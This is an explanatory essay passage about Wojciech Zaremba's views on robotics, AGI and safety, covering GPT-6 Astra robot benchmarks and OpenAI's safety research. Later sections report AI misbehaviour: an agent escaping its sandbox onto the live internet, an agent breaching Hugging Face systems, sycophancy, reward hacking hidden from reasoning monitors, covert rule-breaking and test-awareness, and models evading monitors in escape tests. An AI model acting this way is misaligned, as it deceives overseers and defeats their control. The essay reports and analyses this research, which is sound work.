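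Money probably played a part too. Shao reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, preparations for a possible IPO in early 2027, and pressure from Altman to drop "side quests", including Sora. Either reason would have justified merging the team, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

Sources disagree about how long the second team lasted. Shao says OpenAI rebuilt it in 2024. The Decoder, citing a Wired report, starts from job advertisements that appeared in January 2025. 宋 counts only 166 days, starting on 31 May 2026, when Altman announced in a post that "OpenAI Robotics" was hiring. But Altman said in the same post that the team had grown out of research on simulating the world over the previous year, and the lab was older still, so the 166 days cover only the time the team had that name.

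### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and advertised it for office work, programming and 3D modelling. According to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Astra's 3D models made people wonder whether it could control a robot. An OpenAI employee soon had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

The result that Shao and others cite comes from *Astranomy* (2026), a study by Yang, Khetan and Zhang of Nvidia. They tested Astra in simulation on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 tabletop tasks in which a robot picks things up and puts them somewhere. Some depend on recognizing the right object, others on working out a procedure such as stacking, and others on understanding instructions such as "pick the orange and the lime". Astra got no further training for the robot. It succeeded 66.3% of the time when it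 produced the movements directly, and 74.8% when it worked as an agent that kept a record of the whole attempt and checked the results of its actions. The best specialized model succeeded 51.0% of the time.

Each successful attempt by the agent used about 30.9 million tokens, the small units in which a model processes text and images, at an estimated cost of $36.40. The simulator was paused while Astra worked out what to do, which took 18.56 seconds per call on average. By comparison, a BMW production line allows 37 seconds for loading a part, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). The delay is even worse for walking. In a test in the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated movement took 250 calls of about 40 seconds each, or more than two and three-quarter hours. Zaremba's complaint that a robot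 cannot wait for an answer still applies.

Astra was also much worse at tasks that required precise contact. On a real arm, it put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports similarly uneven results from an early test on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Astra's average success rate was 22.48%, about three points above the best specialized model's, but it failed completely at some tasks that specialized models often managed.

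In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the software around the model was partly to blame. In the standard RoboDojo set-up, a program sends Astra three camera images and the measured positions of both arms. Astra replies with a target position, angle and opening for a gripper. An ordinary motion planner works out how to move the joints, the simulator carries out the movement, and the program reports how far the gripper ended up from its target. Astra gets no depth measurements or object positions.

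Wang and colleagues changed this software step by step and kept the model the same. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partly finished tasks.

| Set-up (each row adds to the one above) | Score on precision tasks | Score on all tasks | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software, which keeps only the latest images | 12.7 | 29.7 | 22.5% |
| Keeps every image from the attempt | 9.4 | 34.7 | 27.1% |
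| Stops each movement after about 0.8 seconds for a new look | 25.0 | 38.0 | 31.0% |
| Adds readings from the grippers | 19.7 | 39.8 | 33.3% |
| Adds depth estimated from the images | 20.6 | 42.4 | 35.4% |
| Lets Astra run code to calculate 3D positions, with no limit on decisions | 29.1 | 50.3 | 43.3% |

Small differences in the precision column mean little because it is based on few attempts, and the first row's precision and success figures come from a larger test than those in the other rows. But the overall trend clearly shows that much of Astra's apparent clumsiness came from software that discarded useful images and let bad movements run to the end. Precision was still its weakest area, and the final version cost at least $12.53 per attempt.

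Newer models have improved quickly. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for the original Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Better hands are unlikely to explain a doubling in two months, so this result also counts against the view that hardware is the main obstacle. Anthropic reported 64.9% on RoboDojo for its Claude Fable 5.2, against 29.8% for the original Astra in the same set-up.

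These results support Zaremba's decision to work on general-purpose models first, although he had expected the help to come from video. But while the outside researchers gave Astra no robot training themselves, they could not rule out that OpenAI had trained it on recordings from its lab.

According to *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026), Russ Tedrake of MIT cautions that companies with robots on factory floors gather physical data specific to each site, which general datasets cannot reproduce. O'Shei adds that a robot relying on a distant data centre has a problem when the connection fails. Tedrake's point fits the GR00T 2 result, where a few minutes of local data accounted for most of the difference. Each company may still not need to build its own model from scratch, since a general-purpose model could also learn from local data.

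Many developers are combining the two kinds of model. In the Mercedes trial, one Google model tracked the job's progress while another, trained on robot actions, moved the arms and hands. In a different experiment, Astra only checked the movements that a specialized model proposed, and the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83%, according to 数智前线. Altman's demonstration in 2027 won't settle whether a specialized model is needed, because a company can choose what it demonstrates. A more informative test would give both kinds of model the same real job for several weeks, without pausing the work for either, and count the failures and the cost.

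### Digital work, driving, then homes

Zaremba told Fridman that he expected AI to succeed in digital work first, then in driving, and only later in homes, where a robot has to touch things. A self-driving car mostly has to avoid touching anything, so it doesn't face most of the problems that the robot hand had.

The order has held up well. Digital work came first, with coding agents, and driverless taxis are now a regular commercial service in several American cities. Waymo gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week, and according to its own safety analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The cars still handle some unusual situations badly. In 2025 Waymo issued one software recall because its cars had hit gates and chains, and another because they had driven past stopped school buses.

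Waymo got this far as a company devoted to driving, and it kept going for years while its cars gathered data. Zaremba thought a robotics company should have done the same, and Waymo's progress is a reason to doubt that merging a specialized team into general research is always faster. Robots that handle objects are further behind. GPT-6.2 Astra still failed almost six in ten attempts on XDOF's real robots.

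## Zaremba on AGI and safety, and the views against

Zaremba left robotics because he thought text and code offered a faster way to AGI. He based that choice on a belief about what a model learns when it predicts the next word, which he explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

### Prediction as compression

Zaremba said that predicting a text is equivalent to compressing it, because anyone with a good predictor needs to store only its mistakes. Information theory makes this exact. If a model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, a program can store that word in about

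−log₂ *p* bits.

A word with a probability of 1 in 2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The bits for all the words add up to the size of the compressed text. Training a model like GPT-3 reduces this total, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

Zaremba's next claim is more debatable. He thought that to compress text well, a model has to learn how the world behind it works. He described an ideal prediction method that goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which treats any task as predicting the next bit in a string of zeros and ones. The method lists every program that produces the string so far, gives a program of length *L* bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ so that shorter ones count for more, and combines their weighted predictions of the next bit. Nobody can run it, because it needs unlimited memory and time. Zaremba thinks of training a neural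 network as a practical search of the same kind, which strengthens whatever parts of the network come closest to the right answer.

Fridman brought up the Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing Wikipedia without losing any information. He doubted that perfect compression was the right goal, since intelligence is messy. Zaremba answered that you can store the errors. That deals with Fridman's objection, but a harder one is that a model that compresses people's writing well must also predict its many mistakes.

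Zaremba believed that computing power, algorithms and data multiply one another, so doubling all three would bring eight times the progress. He said internal studies had found that more of the gains so far came from computing power than from algorithms. But spending can't grow exponentially forever, and he gave $10 trillion as an impossible sum. Fridman pointed out that computers could also get better for the same money. Zaremba agreed, and thought networks might still be small. He put the brain at 100 trillion parameters, which is about 570 times as many as GPT-3 has, though he said it was unclear how to convert synapses into parameters.

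### Ladder or spaceship

Zaremba expected AI to become superhuman in some abilities and stay subhuman in others, and said he would be surprised if it overtook people in all of them at once. His prediction has held up well. In late 2026, AI was proving famous theorems, while GPT-6 Astra still usually failed to fit a puzzle piece into its slot with a robot arm.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI with uneven abilities could still become very useful or very dangerous, because it only has to surpass enough human abilities. He adds that the more of them it surpasses, the harder it is to tell how capable it is. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *An Alien Mind*.

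Critics of GPT told OpenAI that it was building a taller and taller ladder to the moon when it needed a spaceship. They had a reasonable case in 2021. GPT-3 needed far more training text than any person reads, and its writing lost coherence after a few paragraphs. A bigger model might do the same things better and still lack something AGI requires. Zaremba called this a scientific question and wanted to keep building to find out.

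Zaremba had an idea of what to add to next-word prediction. When Biewald asked him on Gradient Dissent which research topic was underrated, he named models that decide how much computing to spend on a problem, for instance through an "inner monologue". Today's reasoning models work much like this, writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, credits Zaremba with starting the team behind them. Pachocki says OpenAI became confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of such models. The critics were therefore right that next-word prediction needed something more, but reasoning models are built on top of pretrained ones, so next-word prediction was still useful in building them.

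### The Riemann hypothesis

Fridman asked for a strong test of intelligence, and Zaremba said it would be very impressive if a machine could settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Fridman predicted that as soon as a machine proved it, people would say the problem had been easy. Zaremba thought there was no ultimate benchmark, because researchers have to invent new ones as AI catches up with the old.

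Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, and a 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but told Mowshowitz's readers that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

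Fridman's prediction looks wrong so far, at least for this problem. The headline in Understanding AI called the problem the most famous in mathematics, and people focused on checking the proof and didn't rush to belittle it. But people seem to be getting used to such results. In a blog post on 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed an AI-assisted paper on quantum computing that would have been a top result of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten within days.

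A computer can also check answers in mathematics, an advantage Zaremba had noticed in programming, but there is no such check for whether a model is safe.

### Three stages of risk

Zaremba told Biewald that AI might destroy humanity, but that the danger would come in stages. AI would first become hugely valuable, and people might lose their jobs. Then it would become a threat to national security, as people used it to run bots, manipulate the elderly or sway elections. It would threaten humanity's existence only after that. He wanted people to worry mainly about the early stages while keeping the last in mind.

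Zaremba's gloomy story starts with several organizations competing to build superhuman AI because it is so valuable. Both people and the AIs themselves keep modifying its code. He compared this to mutations in DNA, which sometimes produce a cancer that works against its host. The AIs that survive will be the ones that spread most, whatever their makers wanted.

Biewald doubted the analogy because plants and animals change one generation at a time, whereas AIs could communicate or all be updated at once. He thought they might settle into a stable balance. Zaremba granted that there could be thousands of benign AIs, but said one might still go wrong, and the others might not have been trained to defend against it. In his hopeful story, AI cures diseases and then leaves for the stars, competing with people no more than people compete with crystals. Biewald noted that the AI keeps consuming resources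 in both stories.

Zaremba refused to put a probability on existential risk because his estimate moved with things like the political climate. Other researchers have given one. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in *My views on "doom"* (2023). Such a figure is a guess, but other people can argue with it and see when it changes.

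The stages have also overlapped more than Zaremba implied. *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. This small loss of control happened while AI was still spreading through ordinary business.

### Releasing AI in small steps

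Zaremba's main proposal for safety was *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of slightly better systems and letting people criticize each one. He told Fridman that OpenAI didn't fully understand what its models could do, and that one of the best ways to find out was to let others probe them. If OpenAI instead held back a powerful system while the gap between it and anything the public had seen kept growing, its eventual release might have a "random chaotic impact on the world". GPT-3 was a chance to learn how such systems fail while the stakes were low.

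However, every release also shows competitors what is possible and how much it is worth. Zaremba told Biewald that he wanted OpenAI to compete against bad outcomes, not other laboratories, but his own pessimistic scenario begins with competition between laboratories. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), which describes asking forecasters how the launch might speed up the race. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and publicized the model more quietly.

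Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other AI. Yet in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he says that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" given the stakes. Iterative deployment doesn't determine how fast to go, because a company can release models in small steps but too quickly to learn from each one.

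Zaremba also told Biewald that small bad outcomes might be good, because they would convince the public that the problems were real. Sometimes this works. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that had looked good in its own tests but made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew it within days after users complained.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this might not work for the largest failures. Engineers can study a weak AI's mistakes and try again, but an AI strong enough to take over has to be safe the first time. It also differs from the systems they learned on, just as a space probe after launch faces conditions that nobody could fully reproduce on the ground. If they are right, a long record of small, corrected failures is little evidence that engineers can prevent a takeover. Zaremba's argument depends on dangerous behaviour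 appearing early, in a form people can see.

Events in 2026 support part of the argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model that could work on a task for a long time. This limited use exposed failures that the tests before deployment had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests and safeguards. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

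But a model can also do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. On 20 September, an agent in training got onto the live internet when it was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Releasing models gradually to the public would not have prevented this, so the small steps have to begin inside the company, during training.

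### Layers of safety

Zaremba wanted AI to have several layers of protection, as an aircraft does. One would filter the training data, another would use human feedback, and a third would screen the model's output. If each layer misses one problem in ten and the layers fail independently, one problem in a thousand gets through all three, but if they all miss the same problems, one in ten still gets through.

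The September incident shows how easily such a calculation can go wrong. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Unlike an aircraft, an agent trained to finish a task may also search for gaps in its own safeguards and find one.

Zaremba also suggested to Biewald that safety and capability "may be the same thing". A company has commercial as well as safety reasons to control its model, since customers have no use for one that behaves erratically. He said that OpenAI's work on human feedback had started as safety research and ended up making the models more capable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) supports him. It found that people preferred the answers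 of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The Codex paper, which Zaremba co-wrote, contains evidence against the idea. Chen and colleagues gave Codex programming problems preceded by examples of code. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct examples. Asking for correct code helped only a little, and the gap was wider for larger models.

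One would expect this from a model that compresses text, because on GitHub bad code tends to follow bad code. The larger model was better at its training task, which moved it further from what a programmer wants. So capability and safety can grow together if training rewards the right thing, but greater capability doesn't ensure that it does.

### Who should control AGI, and what it should want

Zaremba told Fridman that AGI should not be under the control of a small number of people. He had given Biewald three ways to share its benefits: handing out money, giving away the technology, and letting humanity as a whole decide what to do with it. He deferred on how to do any of this to Sam Altman, whom he trusted as a friend and thought much better at politics than himself. He cited Altman's proposal to tax companies' equity instead of their profits and distribute the proceeds, and Altman's spending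 on a basic-income project.

Relying on one man to spread power creates an obvious tension. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he was back as chief executive within a week. Whoever was right, the board had less power over him than its formal authority suggested. Giving away the technology carries a different risk. In Zaremba's gloomy story, as more people modify more AIs, it becomes more likely that one goes wrong. People could share decisions about AGI without everyone getting a copy, but Zaremba didn't explain how.

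Zaremba wanted an AI friend to wish him well and help him with his own goals, not to maximize the time he spent with it. He thought people could review its conversations and point out where it might have been more loving, and that training could then reward this. Fridman objected that insecurity and possessiveness are part of close friendships. A more practical problem is that people's approval is a poor measure of what is good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely reasons its model became flattering after an update that April.

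### Zaremba's safety work since 2021

Zaremba later worked on safety. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models with text meant to make them break their instructions. The models usually resisted better when they had more time to reason, and in many of the tests the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, even though the models had no special training against them. This is good evidence that making a model more capable can also make it safer. But extra reasoning was less reliable when the rules were ambiguous, which is when a model most needs good judgement.

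Researchers could also monitor the inner monologue. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, including Zaremba, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. They report that a second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. But when they penalized the first model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

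*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), another paper Zaremba co-wrote, describes an attempt to train models not to deceive people. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3. But the trained models also noted more often that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test. This makes the worry about small failures more specific, because tests will give little warning about a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes one.

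According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI introduced automatic monitoring in August that should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they have to pause the run. But models have become harder to monitor. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

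Zaremba had left frontier research by then. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit side, announced that he was joining it as Head of AI Resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, published that June, he writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, meaning getting AI to do what people intend. He now calls this "only one part of the puzzle". Societies made fire safer with hydrants, fire brigades and building codes, and he wants similar protection against AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks. He also wants independent model testing and research on how AI affects young people. The Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for this work.

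"There is no way to align fire," Zaremba told Heath. The comparison fits job losses, which even a perfectly obedient model could cause, and people misusing AI. It fits the models themselves less well, because fire doesn't deceive anyone or pursue goals, and Zaremba warns in his own essay that AI might do both. Pachocki, his former colleague, still calls alignment the core problem in AI research. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*, the Foundation has also appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI.
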